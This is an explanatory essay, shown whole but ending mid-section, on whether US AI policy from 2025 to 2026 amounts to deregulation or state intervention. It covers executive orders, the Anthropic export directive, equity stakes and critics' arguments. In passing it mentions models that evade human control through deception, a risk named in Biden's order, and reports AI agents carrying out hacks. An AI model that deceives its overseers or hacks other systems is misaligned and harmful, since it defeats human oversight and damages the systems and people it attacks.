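# Is the United States AI policy of 2025 to 2026 deregulation or state intervention?

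## What has Washington done about AI since January 2025, and what would count as deregulation or intervention?

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence. Since Donald Trump began his second term as president on 20 January 2025, federal AI policy has come mostly from the White House and the departments under it, through orders, letters, contracts, share purchases and agreements with companies. Some observers call this policy deregulation and say its main effect is to free AI companies from legal duties and oversight. Others call it intervention and say the government is steering the AI industry heavily, by means that people do not usually call regulation.

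There is evidence for both deregulation and intervention. On the first day of his term, Trump revoked the AI safety order of the previous president, Joe Biden. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also states that its new review process does not authorise any compulsory licensing of AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to keep its newest models from foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States. The ban meant that Anthropic needed a licence,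 but under a different law.

### Timeline

The White House web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists eleven executive orders on AI between January 2025 and June 2026. The most important appear below, along with actions that were not executive orders.

- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI safety.
- 23 January 2025: Trump orders agencies to review and undo policies made under Biden's order.
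- May 2025: The administration drops the "AI diffusion rule", Biden's worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- July 2025: Congress removes a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, with orders on data centres, AI exports and "woke AI".
- August 2025: The government agrees to take shares in Intel and a cut of Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China.
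- 24 November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific discovery.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order directing federal agencies against state AI laws.
- March 2026: AI companies sign a pledge at the White House on the electricity costs of data centres.
- March 2026: The Defense Department labels Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".
- 2 June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary process for government review of frontier models before release.
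- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models.
- 30 June 2026: The Commerce Department withdraws that order.
- 29 September 2026: Six AI and chip companies sign a voluntary safety accord with Trump.
- 3 December 2026: Officials and company leaders set the first deadlines under the accord.

This list includes no act of Congress, though members keep drafting bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan put forward in June 2026. A list like this also leaves out a good deal. In *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*, Hendrix and Lennett (2026) compiled the documents the White House published in the first year, and warned that their timeline did not capture rules and guidance from the Commerce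 Department, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies.

### The tools, and whom each one binds

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A federal statute needs the president's signature after Congress passes it, unless Congress overrides a veto. It binds everyone it covers, including the government, and outranks state law, so Congress can displace state rules (preemption). State legislatures also pass their own statutes. Writing for Georgetown Law about the Action Plan, Matthew Sparks counted 45 of the 50 states with at least one AI law, most often against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse or fake "revenge porn".

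Congress often writes laws in general terms and leaves an agency to fill in the detail by rule. The agency ordinarily does this through notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the substantial ones and publishes a final rule. The rule then binds private parties much as a statute does, though a company that thinks the agency has exceeded its powers can ask a court to strike it down. Repealing a rule normally takes the same steps, and the process commonly takes a year or more. Congress exempted export controls from this procedure in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which matters because much recent AI policy concerns exports.

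An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it binds private firms only where a statute gives the power. A later president can cancel it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's. Press reports tend to blur these limits. When Trump signed the December 2025 order, headlines said he had blocked state AI laws, and Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) that an executive order cannot do this. Agencies can still sue a state or withhold money if the president tells them to, and The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported worry among officials in California, the state that has enacted the most AI regulations since 2016.

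Guidance covers the memos, plans, technical standards and advisory opinions in which officials explain how they read the law or mean to use their powers. Any agency can publish it. It does not bind private parties, and officials can change their minds even after firms have planned around it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes one example. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export office advised that using software remotely, over the cloud, is not an export. Companies relied on that advice for years, and the opinions were still on the office's website when the department took the opposite view in its letter to Anthropic. The end of the diffusion rule is another example. Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) reports that Trump scrapped the rule in May 2025. Mayer Brown more exactly describes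 a policy of not enforcing it, which officials can reverse without making a new rule.

The same office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issues the export licences that certain goods, software and technology need before they can leave the country or reach a foreign national inside it. The bureau usually publishes which items need a licence for which destinations, and the requirement binds anyone who holds the item, including a foreign firm that wants to resell it. But it can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which need not be made public, saying that particular transactions now need a licence. Anthropic received such a letter, which the government had not disclosed when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this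 use of export law unprecedented. According to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, the restriction lasted eighteen days, which is too short a time to issue a rule through notice and comment, let alone repeal it.

A government contract binds a company because the company agrees to it. Within procurement law, any agency with money to spend can set conditions for the companies that choose to sell to it. One of the July 2025 orders requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). A developer with no federal customers can ignore it. The government can also refuse to buy from a company. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding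 that a supplier endangers national security, and it shuts the supplier out of some or all government business. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) notes that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months before the Commerce Department's letter.

An equity stake is ownership of part of a company. The government needs legal authority and money to acquire one and, depending on the deal, gets a claim on profits and sometimes a vote. The stake puts no duty on other firms. The largest so far is in the chipmaker Intel. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that officials in effect converted a grant under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act into shares worth $8.9 billion. The government holds 9.9 per cent of Intel, has no seat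 on the board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Owning shares therefore need not give the government control, although the paper leaves open how much influence the Commerce Department might have in future.

Several entries in the timeline fit none of these categories because they are promises. In March 2026, Amazon and other firms signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) presented as a way to make AI companies pay for upgrades to the power grid. The September accord is one page long and not legally binding. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to stop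 their systems from hacking into others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes four official deadlines for the accord, including the end of December for hiring outside safety auditors.

### Two questions that people run together

Regulation in the strict sense means duties that are based on a law and that courts will enforce. Deregulation means removing or weakening those duties or the oversight that enforces them. A government can do it by repealing a rule, declining to enforce one, or stopping another level of government from making one. Industrial policy is the government's use of money, ownership, trade or permits to try to change which industries or firms grow.

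Deregulation reduces the legal duties on AI developers. Industrial policy is the state directing the industry, for instance by deciding which firms get capital, customers or access to foreign markets. People often treat the two as opposites because they picture a single line from the free market to the state. But a government can do either, both or neither, and there are historical examples of all four combinations.

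The European Union's AI Act imposes many duties on companies but little state direction. It requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, though Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds important limits in that duty. The Act itself lets investors and customers decide which companies grow.

By contrast, the federal government supported American railways in the 1860s well before it broadly regulated them. CSIS recounts that the Lincoln administration repeatedly invested capital, paid rewards for track laid and gave away land on either side of the line. General federal regulation of the railways began with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887.

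The federal government both supported and regulated early American aviation. After the Air Mail Act of 1925, the Post Office paid private carriers to fly the mail, and CSIS says this support had a major effect on the young aircraft industry. A 1926 statute then introduced federal licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft.

The American commercial internet of the late 1990s is probably the nearest example of an industry with few duties and little government direction. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted, and in 1997 the Clinton administration's policy on electronic commerce let private companies lead. Even this example is not pure, because public money had paid for much of the underlying network.

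Deciding where a country stands on either question takes judgement. It is unclear whether a rule that nobody enforces should count as a duty, or whether a "voluntary" promise should count if a company that breaks it might lose its export licence. Some measures also bear on both questions. An export licence is both a legal duty and a way to steer trade. Faster permits for data centres, which Trump ordered in July 2025, reduce the duties on builders and favour one industry over others. Preemption is even harder to classify, because a federal law that cancelled state AI rules without replacing them would reduce developers' duties, but only through a forceful use of central power.

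### Who holds each reading

Trump's officials describe their AI policy as deregulation and claim credit for it. In his order of 2 June 2026, Trump attributed AI investment and growth to "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Some of their sharpest critics agree that the policy is deregulation but object to the lack of safeguards. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) attacks the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance, and calls for stronger regulation.

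People on both the left and the right hold the intervention reading. Nelson (2026), *The mirage of AI deregulation*, is its best-known statement, and Brian Chen made a related case that month in *The Big AI State*, for the research institute Data & Society. Nelson worries that executive discretion, the power of officials to decide case by case without a published general rule, comes at the expense of public accountability. If voters believe the government has simply stepped back, they have little reason to ask how an official chose one company over another. People who favour free markets can share the intervention reading out of a different concern, that political connections may come to matter more than competition. CSIS lists that danger, which it calls cronyism, among the risks of government shareholding.

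## What is the evidence that the policy is deregulation?

On his first day in office, Trump cancelled the order that required AI developers to tell the federal government about their most powerful models. Three days later he told agencies to find and undo what they had done under it. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 extended this review to every federal rule that might slow AI. That December the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, cited the plan when it cancelled a settlement with an AI company. In September 2026 Trump was still rejecting new rules, although the heads of several leading AI companies were by then asking for more oversight. These actions are the strongest evidence that the policy is deregulation, but how strong it is depends on how much law they removed.

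### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of its 36 pages are instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also led to requirements for companies. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

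The definition covered broadly trained models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons, models that find and exploit software flaws automatically, and models that evade human control through deception. A developer had to report its training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, and how it guarded them. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour.

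Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and capacity. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about twelve days to reach the general training threshold. The duty therefore applied to a handful of very large developers and data centre owners.

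Section 4.2 gave officials information but no power to block a model, and companies needed no licence to train or release one. The section required companies to report test results but did not plainly require them to run tests. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute that criticised Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, nevertheless described it as imposing testing as well as reporting. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

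The rest of the order told officials what to study, write or propose. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory, had to write guidelines for red-team testing. The Energy Department had to build tools to test whether models could help someone create nuclear or biological threats. The Commerce Department had to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their servers.

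None of these instructions bound AI developers when Biden signed the order, but some could lead to rules that would. For example, the Department of Homeland Security had to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Other agencies then had to take steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory.

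### What Trump's first orders ended

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). That day, the revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from developers and the agencies' unfinished assignments. But revoking an order does not withdraw the guidelines and memos that agencies have already issued under it.

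On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and identify any actions that might hinder American AI "dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. If a change could not be made immediately, officials had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime. The order also required an action plan within 180 days.

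All of this had to be "consistent with applicable law", so an agency that had made a binding rule still had to follow the normal procedure to repeal it. The only documents with a firm deadline were two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI, which Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise. The office issued replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, which *What to Know About America's AI Action Plan* (Loeb & Loeb, 2025) treats as a first sign of larger changes to come. These memos bind federal agencies and affect developers only when they supply those agencies.

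### What the Action Plan added, and what agencies did

The American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* counts 103 policy actions in the Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The full text, in AGORA's AI policy database entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls them "recommended". The plan did not create or repeal any law. Its deregulatory part begins with a proposal for the science office to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. The budget office would work with every agency to find and repeal rules, guidance, policy statements and agreements between agencies that "unnecessarily" hinder it.

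The plan also proposed that the FTC review investigations it had opened under Biden, along with its past orders and settlements, and try to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. NIST would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would set up "sandboxes", in which companies could try out AI products quickly if they shared their data and results. The plan further recommended speeding up permits for data centres and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws.

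Despite the attention the NIST proposal received, deleting a topic from the framework frees nobody from a legal obligation, because companies follow the framework by choice. The deletion does change what the government treats as a risk, and Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025) objected to this in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*. The three, who work for the consumer group Public Citizen, accused the administration of putting political preferences ahead of scientific evaluation.

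The FTC review produced a clearer result. Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing tool that could draft customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving users the means to deceive consumers. The case was one of five in a sweep called Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any AI service for writing reviews. The FTC's outgoing majority approved the settlement on 16 December 2024, over the dissents of Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

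A year later Ferguson was chairman, and the commission voted 2–0 to cancel the settlement. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identifies this as the agency's first action to carry out the plan. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners argued that the original complaint did not describe a breach of the law. They recognised three situations in which a tool's supplier can be liable for a customer's deception: it provides the deceptive material itself, sells a product that is deceptive by nature, or knows (or has reason to know) that the customer will break the law. The complaint showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published a false one. Ferguson had written in his dissent that the old theory would also make pencil and printer manufacturers liable.

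It is debatable whether this was deregulation. If the complaint was defective, the commission corrected a legal mistake, and a commission with no view on AI might have done the same. But the commissioners took up the case as part of a review the White House had requested, and they also held that the settlement "unduly burdens AI innovation". Their narrow view of liability will help other companies whose tools have both honest and dishonest uses. The effect on open investigations is harder to judge, because the FTC normally keeps them confidential and can close one without announcing it.

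The search for other rules began in September 2025, when the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), the president's science office, asked the public to name by 27 October any federal laws, rules and procedures that unnecessarily hinder AI. Many rejected the question. EPIC, a privacy group, argued in its *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* that existing laws protect people from AI. Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025), in *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*, called on the office to withdraw the request and ask instead how the law should change to deal with AI's risks. They also reported that the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, had answered with a proposal for enforceable, tiered AI rules.

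The request produced comments, which do not change any rule by themselves. The science office cannot repeal another agency's regulation. It can only pass suggestions to the responsible agency, which would usually have to go through notice and comment to repeal a rule.

### The administration's own account

Officials have largely described their aim as deregulation since the start of the term. Vice President JD Vance warned at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He told the other governments that he hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" in their discussions. The Action Plan cites the speech in its notes, which Chiang has reproduced online, and calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

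Pressure to regulate had grown by September 2026, as AI agents had carried out a series of hacks and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for more government oversight. On 14 September, Trump responded on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press report in BNN Bloomberg's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). He also claimed that the industry was already regulated, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Eight days later he also rejected international control, according to *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026).

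These statements are good evidence that the administration opposes general rules that bind every developer, but weaker evidence that it means to leave companies alone. In the same post, Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. A president who acts as the guardrail needs some power over the companies, even if no statute sets out how he will use it.

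### Why supporters and critics agree on the description

Free-market institutes and consumer advocates give similar descriptions of the Action Plan. Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* says the plan clearly favours rapid innovation and less oversight, and mostly approves. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* is also favourable. Branch and colleagues see a turn from oversight to "aggressive deregulation" and call it a gift to large technology companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) describes an effort to minimise as many regulations as possible, existing or future.

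The papers disagree about whether the government should wait before writing AI rules. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* makes the fullest argument for waiting, which it calls strategic forbearance. It argues that nobody knows yet how people will use AI, so rules that officials write now will probably forbid some useful things and miss some harmful ones, and will be hard to undo. In its view, a government that waits can still write better rules later and meanwhile use general laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products.

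The center takes a 2004 law on commercial space travel as its model. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from making safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. The agency still licensed launches and investigated accidents, and companies had to disclose their safety records to passengers. The center credits this approach with helping a new industry grow. It argues that this was not deregulation, because Congress only postponed the rules until there was evidence to base them on.

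Critics answer that AI is already hurting people. Branch and colleagues list voice-cloning scams, election disinformation and synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The NYU center cites reports that OpenAI let users adjust its chatbot's personality to attract more daily users, despite repeated evidence that some people were forming dangerous attachments to chatbots. It also complains that AI companies want freedom from rules while some suggest a federal rescue if their spending goes wrong. Khosla and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of American adults favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

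Branch and colleagues also argue, as businesses might, that companies need predictable rules. They say that a policy one president builds by revoking another's orders can be revoked in the same way, with years of litigation to follow.

The argument for waiting supports delaying detailed new rules much better than it supports revoking Biden's reporting requirement in section 4.2. Waiting is useful only if officials learn something in the meantime, and the reports gave them a way to learn about the most powerful models while placing little burden on smaller firms. Congress kept licensing and accident investigations in the space law while it held back other rules, whereas Trump ended the AI reports without replacing them with another reporting duty.

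### How much law was there to remove?

The Action Plan says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is accurate, because most of that regime did not yet exist. The few binding federal measures aimed specifically at AI companies were the reporting duty in section 4.2 of the order, settlements with individual firms such as Rytr, and export rules. One of those export rules, the AI diffusion rule, would have been a much heavier burden than section 4.2, and officials stopped enforcing it in May 2025. Most of what the administration prevented was law that might have come later. Preventing it supports the deregulation reading, but nobody can measure the effect, because nobody knows which of Biden's projects would have ended in binding rules.

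Most of the law that applies to AI is general law, and most of that is still in force. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices whether or not a company uses software to commit them. When the FTC announced the end of the Rytr settlement, it promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that lie about what their AI can do. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the laws against discrimination at work. A lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. People can still sue over injuries under ordinary liability law.

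The answers to the science office's request show how far this general law reaches. The International Center for Law & Economics listed as federal obstacles to AI rules that officials had written for people or for machines that do not change. Pilots must hold medical certificates, which makes no sense for software. Cars must have brakes that a foot can operate. General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car in January 2018, waited fifteen months for the regulator to invite public comment, and withdrew its request in 2020 without a final decision. Makers of medical devices must seek a new review after any significant change, which is awkward for a diagnostic program that improves as it reads more scans.

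Cutting these rules for AI would clearly be deregulation, and it would directly affect patients and passengers. The center wants to replace them with performance tests, such as whether a car can stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. Congress has also considered a quicker route, the SANDBOX Act, which has not become law. The bill would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* criticizes it as an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

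Trump was therefore partly right to say that the industry is already regulated. But general laws mostly deal with particular uses of AI, or with harm after it has happened. They do not require developers of general-purpose models to tell the government what they are training, or what their tests found, before people start using the models. Section 4.2 did require this, and it was the main legal duty that frontier developers lost in January 2025.

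Some of the people who welcomed the loss of written rules later missed them. In June 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Supporters had noticed the tension earlier. The Reason Foundation warned that the Action Plan departed from a purely free-market approach by giving agencies wide discretion on politically sensitive questions. Branch and colleagues wrote of deregulation but also accused the government of asserting control over the political content of the AI it buys. By October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing an unpublished federal framework for AI models as a "de facto" licensing system, which is more than Biden's order had imposed.

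## Who says it is really intervention, and what do they argue?

Critics complained that Trump controls the AI industry too closely well before the crackdown that upset AI executives in June 2026. A free-market institute said so soon after the Action Plan of July 2025, followed by Sacha Alanoca and Maroussia Lévesque that October and Alondra Nelson and Brian Chen in January 2026. They all wrote before the letter to Anthropic and the review of frontier models, so they based their arguments on share purchases, trade deals, building permits, visas and research grants. They described the policy in much the same way despite their very different politics.

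### Nelson: regulation rearranged

Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published *The mirage of AI deregulation* in Science on 15 January 2026 and explained it at length a week later in an online discussion at Data & Society. Her central claim is that the administration has rearranged AI regulation rather than removed it.

Nelson grants that some rules have gone. The Trump administration shut down or constrained Biden-era work by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on fraudulent claims about AI, by the FTC on monopoly, and by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on discrimination by hiring tools. But she argues that a government can cut written rules and still steer a technology, and that this one has "stepped sideways" into boardrooms, embassies and visa offices. Her examples are shares in Intel, export controls on chips, tariffs, deals over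 critical minerals, decisions about who gets a visa and which research gets money, and repeated attempts to stop the states from legislating.

Her worry about accountability is about procedure. She calls ordinary rulemaking deeply imperfect, but says the newer tools involve no public notice, comment period or judicial review. She asked who had decided that there should be a "golden share", presumably the one with veto rights that the government took in U.S. Steel in June 2025.

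A libertarian could accept most of this argument, because it does not depend on wanting more government. Nelson said that less government may be better in some cases, as long as what remains is accountable. It is harder to accept her claim that the administration was intervening in AI more aggressively than any administration in at least a generation had intervened in any policy area, given that the Treasury owned about 60 per cent of General Motors in 2009. Her statement about judicial review is also too broad, as the two least familiar levers on her list show.

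### Visas and research grants

Most accounts of Trump's AI policy leave out visas and research funding. Nelson named both without giving figures, and the figures support her unevenly.

Visas matter to AI because many of the people who build it in America come from other countries. The think tank MacroPolo traced the backgrounds of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

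On 19 September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 charge on new petitions for the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars. He imposed the charge under a statutory power to restrict the entry of foreigners, without taking public comments, and it took effect two days later. His proclamation also let the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest, so one official could exempt every AI company or only one. A laboratory that pays its researchers millions can easily afford the charge, but a start-up or a university may not be able to.

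This fits Nelson's description well, except that a court reviewed the charge. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued, and a federal judge upheld it in December 2025. That same month the Department of Homeland Security changed the H-1B lottery to favour better-paid workers, using an ordinary rule with a published proposal and a comment period.

The charge is also probably not AI policy. It covers accountants and engineers of every sort, and most of the complaints in the proclamation were about outsourcing firms that replace American workers with cheaper ones. If anything, the charge makes AI "dominance" harder to achieve. Industrial policy has to be deliberate, and this charge seems to have affected AI only incidentally. Policy on foreign students has been too erratic to count as steering. In May 2025 the State Department promised to revoke the visas of Chinese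 students, including those in "critical fields", but by August Trump said 600,000 of them would be welcome. The Institute of International Education found that new foreign enrolments at American colleges fell by 17 per cent that autumn.

Research grants are a better example. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science, cancelled more than 1,500 grants in spring 2025, many of them on diversity or misinformation, saying they no longer matched its priorities. For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion but keep its spending on AI and quantum computing roughly level. In August 2025 Trump also told agencies to have senior political appointees review new grants. Officials thus favoured AI over other sciences and disfavoured some research on technology's effects on society.

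They did not get everything they wanted. Congress gave the foundation $8.75 billion, in a bill that Trump signed the day after Nelson's talk, and in August 2025 a federal judge ordered the foundation to restore grants it had suspended at the University of California, Los Angeles. The foundation's budget is also small compared with private spending on AI. According to Chen's *The Big AI State*, five technology companies put about $342 billion into AI and data centres in 2025, about 39 times the foundation's whole budget for 2026. Federal grants can change what graduate students learn and which questions universities study, but they have little effect on what OpenAI or Google builds.

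### Chen: the state organises the market

Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, also concedes that the administration has deregulated by weakening environmental reviews, attacking state AI laws and revoking Biden's orders. But he argues that the same government is organising the market for AI. It lowers the risk of building data centres (derisking), helps American companies sell AI abroad and buys shares in their suppliers.

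Chen first points to the economy's dependence on AI investment. He cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that, without investment in data centres and information technology, American output would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025. A president who wants growth therefore has good reason to keep that investment going, but it may not pay off. J.P. Morgan calculated that $5 trillion of global spending on AI infrastructure would need $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn investors a 10 per cent return. Governments mostly derisk industries that investors avoid, as the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 did for clean energy. AI already had plenty of investors, so Chen concludes that the aim is to make their returns more certain.

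When Chen wrote, officials had announced most of the tools but barely used them. Trump's July 2025 order on data centres told the Commerce Department to support projects with loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase commitments, but the White House had not said how much or for whom. The Energy Department had picked four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky, and was still weighing proposals. The export programme, whose details were also pending, invites companies to propose "full-stack" packages that run from chips to finished applications, and the winners get priority access to federal finance. The government gave up an estimated $19 billion in 2025 by exempting computer equipment from its tariffs. This is the largest public cost that Chen puts a figure on, though it does not appear as spending.

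Under one clause of the export order, officials may make their support depend on whether the buying country has a "pro-innovation" regulatory environment. Washington would then be using public finance to encourage deregulation abroad, which fits both readings.

Chen objects that the public carries the risk of the AI boom without a matching share of the reward. He wants the government to use the same power for workers and communities rather than withdraw. He asks what would happen if it demanded board seats, worker representation and limits on share buybacks in return for its money, or ran whole sectors as public utilities. He leaves most of these questions for later research.

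Some of his findings weaken the case. He calls the sums of public money so far "modest" and sees little sign that officials want to influence the companies they part-own, although he says a threat to sell the shares might be enough to do so. Support that comes without instructions is closer to a subsidy than to steering, and an administration that simply liked the industry and disliked rules would behave in much the same way.

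### Alanoca and Lévesque: components, not applications

Alanoca and Lévesque, who both study AI regulation, made the narrower argument in the Guardian on 23 October 2025 that the United States regulates the components of AI and mostly leaves the applications alone. Engineers describe AI as a "stack" of layers, with components such as minerals, chips and data centres at the bottom, models in the middle, and applications at the top, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applicants. Someone who looks for a federal version of Europe's rules on hiring software will not find one, and may wrongly conclude that the country does not regulate AI.

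Of the four arguments, this one depends least on a broad definition of "regulation", because chip export controls are binding duties under a statute, and a company that ignores them can face prosecution. The argument also covers the Biden administration. Berkman Klein Center's *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI* (2025), a summary from the Harvard centre where Lévesque is an affiliate, stresses that Biden and Trump have both heavily shaped AI systems in their own ways. Chen found similar continuity. In his last week in office, Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, and in 2024 his administration set up the diplomatic group that now coordinates Trump's export programme. If both presidents did these things, intervention was already American practice when Trump returned, and the change since 2025 is in degree and method.

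However, chip controls do not affect how an American bank or hospital uses AI. They determine who can build advanced AI, particularly which foreigners can. For example, a licence requirement on chip sales to Shanghai does not help a job applicant in Ohio who is rejected by a faulty program.

Alanoca and Lévesque conclude by calling for more transparency towards the public. Lévesque (2026), now a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, lists a longer paper, *Full-Stack AI Regulation*, as under peer review. In an earlier legal article on corporate power, she asks who controls AI regulation. The Berkman Klein Center's *Smoke and Mirrors?* (2025) summarises the article's remedies as a more capable public sector, better use of private expertise and "broadening policy horizons".

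She thinks a statute can leave the problem unsolved. In 2023 she and Florian Martin-Bariteau criticised Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never became law, because it left so much for the government to define later. They wrote that the minister would write the playbook and also be "the de facto judge, jury and executioner" (Berkman Klein Center, *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, 2023). Their criticism is a useful corrective to Nelson's contrast between formal regulation and the newer levers, because a legislature can also give officials a great deal of discretion.

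### The Competitive Enterprise Institute: industrial policy under another heading

In its paper *Trump's AI Action Plan*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington group that campaigns for less regulation, praises the plan's opening appeal to remove red tape, the order against "woke AI" and the removal of diversity language from the NIST risk framework. It objects to much of what comes later in the plan.

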